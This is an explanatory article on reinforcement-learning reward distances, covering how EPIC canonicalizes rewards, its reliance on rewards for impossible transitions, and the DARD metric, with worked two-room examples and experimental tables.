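# Weaknesses of the EPIC reward distance, and the DARD and STARC metrics that followed it

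## What a reward distance measures and how EPIC computes one

A reward distance measures how differently two reward functions would direct an agent in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its main use is to compare a reward function learned from human data with the one people wanted. Anyone with both functions can compute the distance without training an agent on either.

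*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the first widely used reward distance. EPIC has well-documented faults. Its value depends on rewards for events that cannot happen in the environment and on the sample of events used to compute it. A small EPIC distance also guarantees less about an agent's performance than one would hope. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats EPIC as the pioneering work and two later metrics, DARD (2022) and the STARC family (2023), as its successors. A fourth metric, SRRD (2025), is for data that leave most events unsampled.

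### Rewards, policies and regret

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A transition is a triple (s, a, s') of a state, the action the agent takes there, and the state that follows. R assigns a number to every triple, including impossible transitions, which are those with probability zero under the dynamics.

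Suppose an environment has two rooms, Left and Right, and two actions, "go left" and "go right". Each action puts the agent in the named room wherever it starts. If we write a transition as (starting room, action, next room), there are eight transitions, but only four are possible. For instance, (Left, go left, Right) cannot happen. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the reward is +1 for going left, −1 for going right, and 0 on the four impossible transitions. We call this the go-left reward.

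A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) and so on, and a policy is better the higher its expected return. An agent that starts in Left and always goes left gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One that always goes right gets −10, and one that switches rooms at every step gets about −0.53. A reward function's policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by expected return, and the policies at the top are the optimal ones.

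Regret is the return, measured by the true reward, that an agent loses by following a policy chosen using a different reward. If a learning algorithm gets the sign of the go-left reward wrong, the agent goes right forever and its regret is 20. Doubling every reward would double the regret without changing the task, so theorists often divide regret by the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. That gap is also 20 here, so the range-normalized regret is 1, the worst possible value. It is about 0.53 for the agent that switches rooms.

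### Why training a policy is a poor test

For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. Gleave and colleagues note that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images usually requires a learned reward, and that tasks involving people can be far harder to specify. So researchers fit a reward to demonstrations, or to people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours. They usually check the result with the "rollout method", which means training a policy on the learned reward and looking at how the policy behaves.

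Comparing rewards by training policies is slow. Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons among five rewards in PointMass, a toy task in which the agent accelerates left or right along a line. They reported that policy training took over four hours, even with only three random seeds, while a rough EPIC run took 17 seconds. A more precise, full EPIC run took almost two hours and, by their count, queried the reward function about a billion times, compared with 75 million for policy training. EPIC mainly reduces the amount of simulation, using 65,536 environment steps instead of 75 million.

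Training policies to evaluate a reward still takes a lot of computation, because tasks have grown along with computers. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids it because training any policy in its environments is resource-intensive, and finding an optimal one is infeasible when tasks are long and states are continuous. It instead scores a learned reward by how closely that reward's ranking of whole trajectories agrees with the true reward's ranking.

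It is also hard to tell from a bad policy whether the reward is wrong or the optimizer failed on a good reward, because the rollouts look much the same either way.

A learned reward can also be wrong even when it produces good rollouts. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach A, B or C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward ranks A first but C above B. In testing, the agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the error goes unnoticed. If A is unreachable at deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

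Gleave and colleagues found something close to this in their experiments with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. They ran it with two kinds of reward model in PointMaze, where the agent has to get round a wall to a goal. The policies that AIRL trained alongside the two learned rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 by the true reward, about level with the −5.19 they got by training on the true reward. New policies that they trained from scratch on the same learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were apparently reasonable on the transitions the original policies took, and poor elsewhere. Retraining exposed the fault here, so this is more a case against trusting the first policy than against the rollout method itself.

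One could instead check the learned reward on held-out data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that such a test is reliable only for the distribution the data came from, and that an agent optimizing the reward will move off that distribution. They add that policy training can't help prove theorems about reward learning because it is a purely empirical test. Rollouts still have some value, and Gleave and colleagues recommended reporting EPIC in addition to policy-based tests.

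### When two rewards are equivalent

A sensible distance has to be zero between rewards that differ only on paper. Three kinds of change leave the policy ordering alone.

Positive scaling is the simplest. Multiply every reward by the same positive constant, and every return grows by that factor.

Potential shaping takes any function Φ of states, called the potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. The added terms telescope in the discounted return, because each step adds γΦ for the state it enters and the next step, discounted by one more factor of γ, subtracts the same amount. After T steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). This change depends only on the start state, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount. Adding a constant c to every reward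 is the special case where Φ equals c/(γ − 1) everywhere.

In the two rooms, let Φ be 0 in Left and 10 in Right. Shaping then adds 9 for moving from Left to Right, −10 for moving back, −1 for staying in Right and 0 for staying in Left. Going right now gives the higher immediate reward in both rooms, with 8 against 1 from Left and −2 against −9 from Right. But always going left is still the best policy. From Left, it still returns 10, while always going right still returns −10 because the first step's reward of 8 is followed by −2 at every later step.

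*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential shaping preserves optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics, and that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

The third change does need such an assumption. Next-state redistribution changes how reward depends on the next state while keeping the expected reward of each state-action pair the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as S'-redistribution. Suppose the door between the rooms sticks, so that "go left" from Right works only 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for getting through and 0 for being stuck averages 0.8, as does a reward of 0.75 for getting through and 1 for being stuck. Replacing one with the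 other changes no policy's expected return. In the original two rooms, where nothing is random, next-state redistribution can change only the rewards for impossible transitions. Those rewards can take any value because they never enter a return.

This equivalence breaks when the dynamics change. If the door sticks half the time, the two rewards above average 0.5 and 0.875. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved more generally that redistribution under one set of dynamics can give a reward any expected values under a second set, at the state-action pairs where the two differ.

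With the dynamics fixed, two rewards have the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and next-state redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming finitely many states and actions and an agent that can reach every state.

Having the same optimal policies is a weaker condition. Take the go-left reward and make going right from Left cost 100 instead of 1. Always going left remains optimal, but the order below it changes. For an agent that starts in Left, always going right now returns −109 and switching rooms at every step returns about −522, whereas under the original reward switching was the better of the two. In general one can keep the optimal policies by choosing any function Ψ of states to serve as the new optimal value, and then setting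 the rewards R₂ so that

E[R₂(s, a, S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. How far the other actions fall short is up to whoever sets the rewards. Skalse and colleagues give a practical reason to care about the whole ordering anyway: reinforcement learning algorithms often miss the global optimum, and an agent that settles for second best had better have the right idea of what second best is.

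EPIC treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by scaling, shaping or both. Gleave and colleagues excluded redistribution because they wanted a comparison that would hold in environments whose dynamics are not yet known. This definition is slightly stricter than that goal requires. For example, suppose the reward for one action in one state is 1 or 0.5, depending on which of two states comes next, and every other reward is zero. Swapping the 1 and the 0.5 changes no policy's rank under any dynamics, because the ranking depends only on how often the agent takes that action in that state. Yet no combination of scaling and shaping produces the swap, so EPIC does not treat the two rewards as equivalent.

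### What kind of distance

A pseudometric is the natural choice here. It is a symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality and can be zero between two different rewards. An ordinary metric would have to assign a positive distance between a reward and the same reward multiplied by two. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to query, for example because it takes human judgement. One can build a proxy within ε of the true reward once and compare every learned reward with the proxy. Each measured distance will then differ from the distance to the true reward by at most ε.

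L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is a metric but works badly as a reward distance. Over the eight transitions of the two rooms, the go-left reward is about 19.1 from its shaped version, which ranks all policies the same way, but only 4 from its negative, which ranks them in reverse. Scaling can make this arbitrarily bad, since, as *STARC* points out, R and cR can be arbitrarily far apart, while εR and −εR can be arbitrarily close.

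The smallest L2 distance between any two members of the equivalence classes is always zero, because scaling brings every class arbitrarily close to the all-zero reward. Gleave and colleagues tested a modified version, NPEC (Nearest Point in Equivalence Class), as a baseline. It holds one reward fixed, searches for the nearest equivalent of the other, and divides the resulting distance by the distance from the zero reward. NPEC need not be symmetric, and outside small tabular problems the search requires gradient descent. In PointMass, NPEC put two equivalent rewards 0.58 apart, while EPIC's estimate was below 0.001. A second baseline, Episode Return Correlation, compares the returns of whole episodes and gave 0.56 for the same pair. Shaping changes each return by −Φ(s₀), so episodes that start in different states have their returns changed by different amounts.

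### The two steps of EPIC

EPIC avoids the search by canonicalization, which maps every reward in an equivalence class to one representative before any comparing takes place. For a reward R, the representative under shaping is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

The capital letters are random variables. S and S' come independently from one distribution over states, and A comes from a distribution over actions. So the first term in the bracket is γ times the average reward for leaving s', the second is minus the average reward for leaving s, and the third is a constant that centres the result. The formula doesn't use the environment's dynamics, because S' has the same distribution whatever the action was.

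To see that shaping drops out, note that C is linear, so C applied to a shaped reward is C(R) plus C applied to the shaping term F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Write m for the average of Φ over the state distribution. The four pieces of C(F) are then:

- F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- γE[F(s', A, S')] = γ²m − γΦ(s')
- −E[F(s, A, S')] = −γm + Φ(s)
- −γE[F(S, A, S')] = −γ²m + γm

The Φ(s') term in the first line cancels with the one in the second, the Φ(s) term cancels with the one in the third, and the fourth line cancels the remaining m terms, so the sum is zero. This requires S and S' to have the same distribution. Otherwise, Φ would have two different averages, which would not cancel.

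The second step removes differences in scale. EPIC compares the two canonicalized rewards on transitions drawn from a chosen distribution, called the coverage distribution. If ρ is the correlation between the rewards, the EPIC distance is the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2). Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance either. The distance runs from 0, for perfect correlation, to 1, for perfect negative correlation. Two uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, although one might expect 0.5. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Gleave and colleagues found about that distance between rewards for running and rewards for backflips.

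Gleave and colleagues let the coverage distribution differ from the distributions inside C. According to Skalse and colleagues in *STARC*, this breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results. Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on regret that shrinks with the distance, if the coverage distribution includes the transitions the optimal policies make.

For small problems, one can compute the EPIC distance exactly. For larger ones, one estimates it from two samples, using transitions to compute the correlation and states and actions to approximate the expectations. The amount of computation grows with the product of the two sample sizes. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 draws for each. Later users take smaller samples. For example, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which tracks rewards over successive rounds of redesign, uses 1,024 transitions and 128 samples for canonicalization.

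### EPIC in the two rooms

The table shows the go-left reward and its shaped version, with Φ again 0 in Left and 10 in Right. All the distributions are uniform, so the eight transitions have equal weight.

| Transition | Possible? | Go-left reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Shaped reward after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, go left, Left | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, go right, Right | yes | −1 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
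| Right, go left, Left | yes | 1 | −10 | −9 | 1 |
| Right, go right, Right | yes | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Left, go left, Right | no | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Left, go right, Left | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, go left, Right | no | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Right, go right, Left | no | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The go-left reward averages zero over the four transitions out of each room, so C leaves it unchanged. The shaped reward averages 4.5 over transitions out of Left, −5.5 over those out of Right, and −0.5 overall. For (Left, go right, Right), the formula gives 8 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = −1. The other rows work the same way, and the last column matches the go-left reward. The correlation is therefore 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. Without the first step, the correlation between the two raw rewards would be about −0.39 and the Pearson distance 0.83, which is closer to 1, the distance between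 perfectly opposed rewards, than to 0.

The distance between the go-left reward and its negative is 1. A reward of +1 for changing rooms and −1 for staying put, again with 0 on impossible transitions, has no correlation with the go-left reward, so its distance from that reward is 0.71.

The cancellation used all eight rows. The average of 4.5 out of Left, for instance, includes a 9 and a 0 that no agent in these rooms could collect. Gleave and colleagues deliberately accepted this because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. They illustrate the benefit of ignoring the training dynamics with two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid, Path and Cliff. The two have the same optimal policy if every move goes where the agent intends. If the agent may slip, the best policy under Cliff accepts a penalty of 1 to detour along the top row, away from a drop with a penalty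 of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, while comparing policies trained on the grid without slipping would have shown no difference.

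## Why EPIC reads rewards on transitions that cannot happen

EPIC removes shaping by averaging rewards over next states, which it draws without regard to the agent's current state. In most environments, nearly all of these transitions are impossible. Including them is useful if the dynamics may change, but it is a problem when one of the rewards is a learned model, because the model's output on an impossible transition may be meaningless.

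### Where the impossible transitions enter

C adds three averages to R(s, a, s'): γE[R(s', A, S')], −E[R(s, A, S')] and −γE[R(S, A, S')]. Each pairs a state with an independently drawn next state, which is how impossible transitions enter the calculation.

In the two-room example, two of the four transitions out of each room cannot happen, or four of the eight overall. With uniform distributions, half the weight in every average therefore falls on impossible transitions.

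The share of impossible transitions grows quickly with the number of states. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) counts the transitions in a 10 × 10 grid where the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. Fewer than 400 are feasible, out of at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state. The 10,000 figure counts only one action for each pair of cells. With all four actions there are 40,000 combinations, and about 1% of them can happen. In a continuous environment, a next state drawn at random is almost never one the agent could reach in a single step.

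EPIC still uses rewards on impossible transitions when the coverage distribution is restricted to real ones. The coverage distribution only determines which canonicalized rewards EPIC correlates, and those rewards already contain averages that include impossible transitions.

Drawing S' from the real dynamics instead would stop the potential terms from cancelling. The term −E[R(s, A, S')] would leave −γ times the average potential of the states reachable from s, which generally varies with s. Sampling this way would also require knowing the dynamics, but Gleave and colleagues assume that the person comparing rewards knows only the states, the actions and the discount factor.

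### The case for reading them

People often learn a reward in one environment and use it in another. Suppose a second reward matches the go-left reward on all four possible transitions but assigns 20 to (Right, go left, Right), where the agent tries to leave Right and fails. That transition cannot happen in the current environment, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way there.

Suppose the door now sticks, so that "go left" from Right fails one time in five. The best policy under the second reward is to keep returning to Right for another chance at getting stuck. Starting from Left, this policy returns about 20.3 under the second reward, compared with 10 for always going left. It returns about −0.6 under the go-left reward, so the agent's regret is 10.6. A comparison limited to transitions that were possible before the door stuck would have given the two rewards a distance of zero.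 EPIC, with uniform coverage over the possible transitions, gives them a distance of 0.85.

By Ng and colleagues' theorem, any added reward other than potential shaping carries the same risk under some dynamics. Someone who doesn't know which dynamics will apply therefore has a good reason to count every such difference.

The usual illustration, the pair of Path and Cliff rewards, is a good argument against comparing only optimal policies, but it doesn't show that a distance has to depend on rewards for impossible transitions. The optimal policies for the two rewards differ only if the agent can slip. Gleave and colleagues computed their EPIC distance of 0.27 with uniform distributions over states and actions inside the averages, and a coverage distribution uniform over state-action pairs, with next states given by deterministic moves. Even an agent that never slips can step on purpose into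 the drop in Cliff, which is next to the path, so the two rewards already differ on possible transitions.

Gleave and colleagues also tested a change of dynamics. They moved the wall in PointMaze, so that policies trained on the old layout ran into it, and kept the distances they had measured in the old layout. With coverage from random actions, two learned rewards were 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward. New policies trained on them scored −6.30 and −5.04 in the new layout, compared with −6.59 for the true reward. The two AIRL rewards, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, led to scores of −22.7 and −29.0. This is encouraging, but the AIRL rewards had already failed when Gleave and colleagues retrained policies in the old layout, so the test mostly confirmed a ranking that was visible before.

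### What a learned reward returns there

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that most of the transitions on which EPIC evaluates a learned reward are absent from its training data. They give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Such a transition is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on, so the reward the model assigns to it is likely to be arbitrarily wrong.

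Bad values on impossible transitions matter because EPIC averages them into the canonicalized reward of every real transition. Shaping that is consistent on real transitions then no longer cancels.

Suppose a learned reward equals the go-left reward plus shaping on the four possible transitions, with Φ equal to 10 in Left and 0 in Right. On the four impossible transitions, the learned reward is 0. The two rewards rank all policies identically, so a distance for this environment should be zero between them.

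| Possible transition | Go-left reward | Shaping term | Learned reward | Learned reward after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, go left, Left | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left, go right, Right | −1 | −10 | −11 | −6 |
| Right, go left, Left | 1 | 9 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Right, go right, Right | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The averages inside C are uniform over all eight transitions:

- Out of Left, the learned reward averages (0 − 11 + 0 + 0)/4 = −2.75.
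- Out of Right, it averages (10 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2.25.
- Overall, it averages −0.25.

For (Left, go right, Right), the formula gives −11 + 0.9 × 2.25 + 2.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = −6, and the other rows work the same way. C leaves the go-left reward unchanged, as before.

With uniform coverage over the four possible transitions, the covariance between the go-left column and the last column is 3.25. Their standard deviations are 1 and about 4.10, so the correlation is 0.79 and the EPIC distance is √((1 − 0.79)/2), or about 0.32. Without canonicalization, the distance would have been 0.36.

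The last column equals the go-left reward plus half the shaping term. C removed only half the shaping because half of each average came from impossible transitions, where the learned reward returned 0 instead of the shaping term required for full cancellation. In the 10 × 10 grid, about 99% of each average would come from such transitions, and C would remove roughly a hundredth of the shaping.

Returning 0 is close to what happens when the only data are rewards recorded on observed transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that unobserved transitions may then have no defined reward, but the usual estimate still divides by the full number of draws, so a missing value counts as zero.

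EPIC does no better when the rewards on impossible transitions are random. In a simulated navigation task, Wulfe and colleagues made a shaped reward return random noise on these transitions. Such noise averages out to about zero, and the EPIC distance between the shaped reward and the true one was 0.64, the same as the Pearson distance between the raw rewards.

The size of the error depends on the potential. With the previous section's potential, where Φ is 10 in Right and 0 in Left, the EPIC distance is 0.85 instead of 0.32 if the learned reward is again 0 on the impossible transitions. The distance was 0 when the shaping extended to all eight transitions.

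The learned reward does not have to be shaped for this to happen. When coverage includes only possible transitions, the rewards on impossible ones affect the result only through each room's average, and those averages act as a potential, so arbitrary rewards on impossible transitions add arbitrary shaping. A reward that matches the go-left reward on every possible transition can be anywhere from 0 to about 0.91 away from it, depending on the four rewards it assigns to impossible transitions.

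All these errors make equivalent rewards look different. Rewards on impossible transitions can also make a harmful reward look close to the true one.

### When the fault does no harm

If a reward model depends on only one of the two states in a transition, it doesn't matter to the model whether the transition between them is possible. If it ignores the next state, for example, R(s, A, S') is just the reward for taking action A in s. The model may still be unreliable if its data never paired that action with that state. In PointMaze, where the moved-wall test was run, the true reward depends only on the current state and the action. Wulfe and colleagues observe that reward models trained there tend to ignore the next state too, which minimizes the effect of EPIC's out-of-distribution queries. EPIC's good results in PointMaze are therefore weak evidence about how it handles rewards that do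 use the next state.

Rewards that depend only on the next state are just as safe. The three averages become γE[R(S')] − E[R(S')] − γE[R(S')], which leaves

C(R)(s') = R(s') − E[R(S')].

The correction is a constant, so EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between the raw rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this simplification. Its rewards come from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". CLIP scores one image at a time, so computing the distance requires only a set of images with the true reward for each, not pairs of states.

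Reward functions written as formulas also avoid this problem, because a formula gives the intended value for every transition. If two formulas disagree on an impossible transition, the reward functions really do differ, whether or not the difference matters in the environment being studied.

A learned reward can become reliable on impossible transitions if its training data include them. Wulfe and colleagues trained one model on ordinary transitions and another on shuffled ones, which paired each state with actions and next states drawn at random from the dataset. In the navigation task, the EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.69 for the first model and 0.014 for the second, although policies trained on the two performed about equally well. This is good evidence that EPIC's out-of-distribution queries caused the large distance. Training on shuffled transitions is harder to use as a remedy,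 because the researchers could label any transition using a formula for the true reward, whereas a person would have no basis for rating an impossible one, such as a robot teleporting across a room.

### Which environments, and which values

Two questions get mixed up in this dispute: which environments the comparison should cover, and whether the reward's values in those environments can be trusted. The first depends on where people plan to use the reward, and the second depends on where the values came from.

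For rewards written as formulas, the only question is which environments to compare them in, and EPIC's approach is reasonable if the dynamics are unknown. The objection is decisive for a learned reward that will be used only in the environment where it was trained, because EPIC includes errors from transitions that will never occur. Wulfe and colleagues concede that evaluating rewards on such transitions makes EPIC robust to arbitrary changes in the dynamics, and that without information about the dynamics, one could justifiably regard two rewards as different if they disagree only on those transitions.

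The hard case is a learned reward in an environment that may change. If the door starts to stick, an agent training on the learned reward will receive whatever the model outputs for a stuck door, however arbitrary. A large EPIC distance is then a reason to suspect that the model could give bad rewards on some transitions, but it is little evidence of whether the model will do so after the change that occurs.

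The two rewards at distance 0.85 show this. One gives 20 for getting stuck, and the other is the go-left reward with Φ equal to 10 in Right and zeros on the impossible transitions. If the door sticks one time in five, the first reward makes the agent go back and forth between the rooms, while the second gives only 1 too much for getting stuck, so always going left remains the best policy. EPIC does not distinguish the two rewards because their canonicalized values on the possible transitions differ only by a constant.

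Part of the problem is that EPIC gives plausible transitions, such as a door sticking, no more weight than impossible ones. For the coverage distribution, Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions and warn that very broad distributions waste probability on impossible ones "like teleporting". Canonicalization can't be limited to plausible transitions in this way, because it must draw next states from the same distribution whatever the current state.

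Skalse and colleagues would use the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be evaluated, even if it differs from the training environment. They don't consider the dependence on dynamics a meaningful limitation, since some of their metrics need only samples from the environment. That works for a sticking door if someone can observe or simulate the door, but not for a deployment environment that nobody can sample yet, which is the situation EPIC was meant for. A developer in that situation could still compare the rewards under several plausible sets of dynamics, and would at least learn which changes make them diverge.

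## DARD: using the dynamics to stay near real transitions

Someone who knows an environment's dynamics and expects them to stay the same has little reason to compare rewards on impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues designed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) for this situation. It has the same two steps as EPIC but draws next states from a transition model (a simulator or learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action).

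### How the shaping cancels

DARD replaces each reward R with

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

A is a random action, as in EPIC. S' is now a state that follows s, and S'' is a state that follows s', both according to the transition model T. The DARD distance is the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards over the coverage distribution.

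Drawing next states from the dynamics leaves behind an average potential that depends on s, which is why EPIC cannot do it. DARD gets rid of that leftover by starting the last average from S' instead of from an arbitrary state. To check, write m' for the average of Φ(S') and m'' for the average of Φ(S''). The four pieces of C_T for the shaping term F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) are then:

- F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
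- γE[F(s', A, S'')] = γ²m'' − γΦ(s')
- −E[F(s, A, S')] = −γm' + Φ(s)
- −γE[F(S', A, S'')] = −γ²m'' + γm'

These terms add up to zero. The cancellation requires S' to have the same distribution in both places it appears, and likewise for S'', but T does not have to be accurate.

The last average, however, uses transitions from S' to S'', which may be impossible in one step because S'' is a state that follows s', not S'. Letting the end state follow S' would avoid this, but the average potential of the end state would then generally differ from m'', and the shaping would no longer cancel.

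### The two rooms again

On the four possible transitions, the previous section's learned reward equals the go-left reward plus shaping, with Φ equal to 10 in Left and 0 in Right. It is 0 on the four impossible transitions. The two rewards rank all policies identically, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.32.

With both actions equally likely, DARD's averages for the learned reward are:

- Out of Left, (0 − 11)/2 = −5.5.
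- Out of Right, (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5.
- In the last term, −0.5, whatever s and s' are.

For (Left, go right, Right), the formula gives −11 + 0.9 × 4.5 + 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −1.

| Possible transition | Go-left reward | Learned reward | After EPIC's C | After DARD's C_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, go left, Left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Left, go right, Right | −1 | −11 | −6 | −1 |
| Right, go left, Left | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
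| Right, go right, Right | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

C_T leaves the go-left reward unchanged, so the two transformed rewards are equal and the DARD distance is 0. The distance would be 0 whatever rewards the impossible transitions had, because DARD never uses them here. Each action leads to the same room wherever the agent starts, so even the transitions in the last average are possible.

### When the last average goes wrong

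That protection depends on how the actions are defined. Suppose the actions are instead "stay" and "switch". The agent can still make the same moves, and the true reward is still +1 for ending a step in Left and −1 for ending it in Right. The learned reward is again a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and 0 on impossible ones, but Φ is now 10 in Right and 0 in Left.

Half the transitions in the last average are now impossible. For example, if s' is Left and the random action is "stay", S'' is Left. But S' is equally likely to be Right, and staying in Right can't lead to Left. The zeros on these impossible transitions halve the last average, so the transformed learned reward is −1.475 for ending in Left and 1.025 for ending in Right. Its correlation with the true reward is −1. The DARD distance is therefore 1, the largest possible, compared with 0.85 for EPIC, even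 though the two rewards rank every policy the same way.

Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that the last average is not perfectly in-distribution. They also write that, given the true transition model, DARD would correctly identify rewards as equivalent if they agree on every realizable transition, but the renamed rooms are a counterexample.

The two-state example is harsh on DARD because an environment that small can't have impossible transitions that are close to possible ones. In a large grid where the agent moves one cell at a time, three quarters of the transitions in DARD's last average are impossible when the agent is away from the walls, but none spans more than three cells, while EPIC's can span the whole grid. A learned reward is more likely to give a sensible value for a jump of three cells than for one of fifteen, and the argument for DARD depends on this.

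Skalse and colleagues also say it is unclear whether a reward and its DARD transform rank policies the same way. EPIC's canonicalization only adds shaping to a reward, so it always preserves the policy ordering. But DARD's last average can depend on s and s' jointly, which a shaping term cannot do. In the renamed rooms, the rankings differ, since the learned reward favours going to Left and its transform favours going to Right. Wulfe and colleagues proved that DARD is a pseudometric but gave no bound on regret.

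### What an estimate costs

Estimating DARD involves sampling transitions from the coverage distribution and, for each one, running the transition model from both s and s' with a set of actions. Wulfe and colleagues space these actions evenly over the whole range instead of taking them from data, because an agent in training may try any action. In their navigation task, each action has two components, and combining eight values of each gives 64 actions.

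The averages out of s and s' then require 64 rewards each. The last average requires 4,096, because it pairs each of the 64 states that can follow s with each of the 64 action-outcome pairs at s'. If the dynamics are random, each action also requires several sampled next states. With N_V transitions, N_A actions and N_T next states per action, the computation grows as N_V × N_A² × N_T².

With 100,000 transitions and deterministic predictions, this comes to about 420 million reward evaluations, fewer than the billion or so in a full EPIC run. But DARD scales worse. For equal sample sizes, Nyanhongo and colleagues report that EPIC's computation grows with the number of transitions times the size of the second sample, while DARD's grows with the number of transitions times the square of that size. An evenly spaced grid of actions also becomes unworkable for robots with more joints. Seven joints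 with eight values each give about two million actions, and over four trillion pairs for every transition. Wulfe and colleagues mention that drawing a smaller sample for the last average, instead of forming every pair, would reduce the computation.

### The main experiment

Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD with EPIC in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, the navigation task mentioned earlier, the agent steers a ball to a goal while other balls bounce around at random. When the agent reaches the goal, it earns a reward, and both it and the goal move to new positions. In Reacher, a robot arm must move its tip to a target. The reward includes a bonus for reaching the target and penalties for the tip's distance from it and for large actions.

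They used six reward models in each environment:

- Ground truth is the true reward.
- Shaping is the true reward plus shaping based on the distance to the goal.
- Feasibility is the hand-made model from the previous section, with the shaped reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones.
- Regress is a neural network trained to predict the shaped reward of individual transitions.
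- Regress OOD is the same kind of network trained on shuffled transitions, the control described in the previous section.
- Preferences is a neural network trained on choices between pairs of recorded behaviours, with the true return deciding each choice.

They measured each model's distance from the true reward with coverage from random actions and then from an expert policy. They also trained a policy on each model and scored it by the true reward. Each figure below is an average over five random seeds, with data collection, reward learning and policy training repeated for each seed.

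Bouncing Balls:

| Reward model | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.61 |
| Shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 0.642 | 0.601 | 12.2 |
| Regress OOD | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 11.9 |
| Regress | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.690 | 0.613 | 12.0 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.697 | 0.650 | 10.8 |

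Reacher:

| Reward model | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 0.529 | 0.221 | 83.4 |
| Regress OOD | 0.031 | 0.130 | 0.027 | 0.061 | 80.4 |
| Regress | 0.050 | 0.184 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.064 | 0.251 | 0.165 | 0.170 | 32.8 |

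The clearest result is for Regress, a good reward model in Bouncing Balls. Its distance from the true reward is 0.028 under DARD but 0.690 under EPIC, which is higher than the 0.642 measured without canonicalization. Wulfe and colleagues created part of this gap deliberately by giving the reward models inputs that would make them vulnerable to impossible transitions, such as the squared distance between other balls' positions before and after a transition.

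EPIC still ranks Regress ahead of Preferences in Bouncing Balls, although the gap is only 0.007 with random coverage. In Reacher, it wrongly places Preferences (whose policy scores 32.8) closer to the true reward than Regress (whose policy scores 82.3). DARD ranks them correctly under both coverage distributions.

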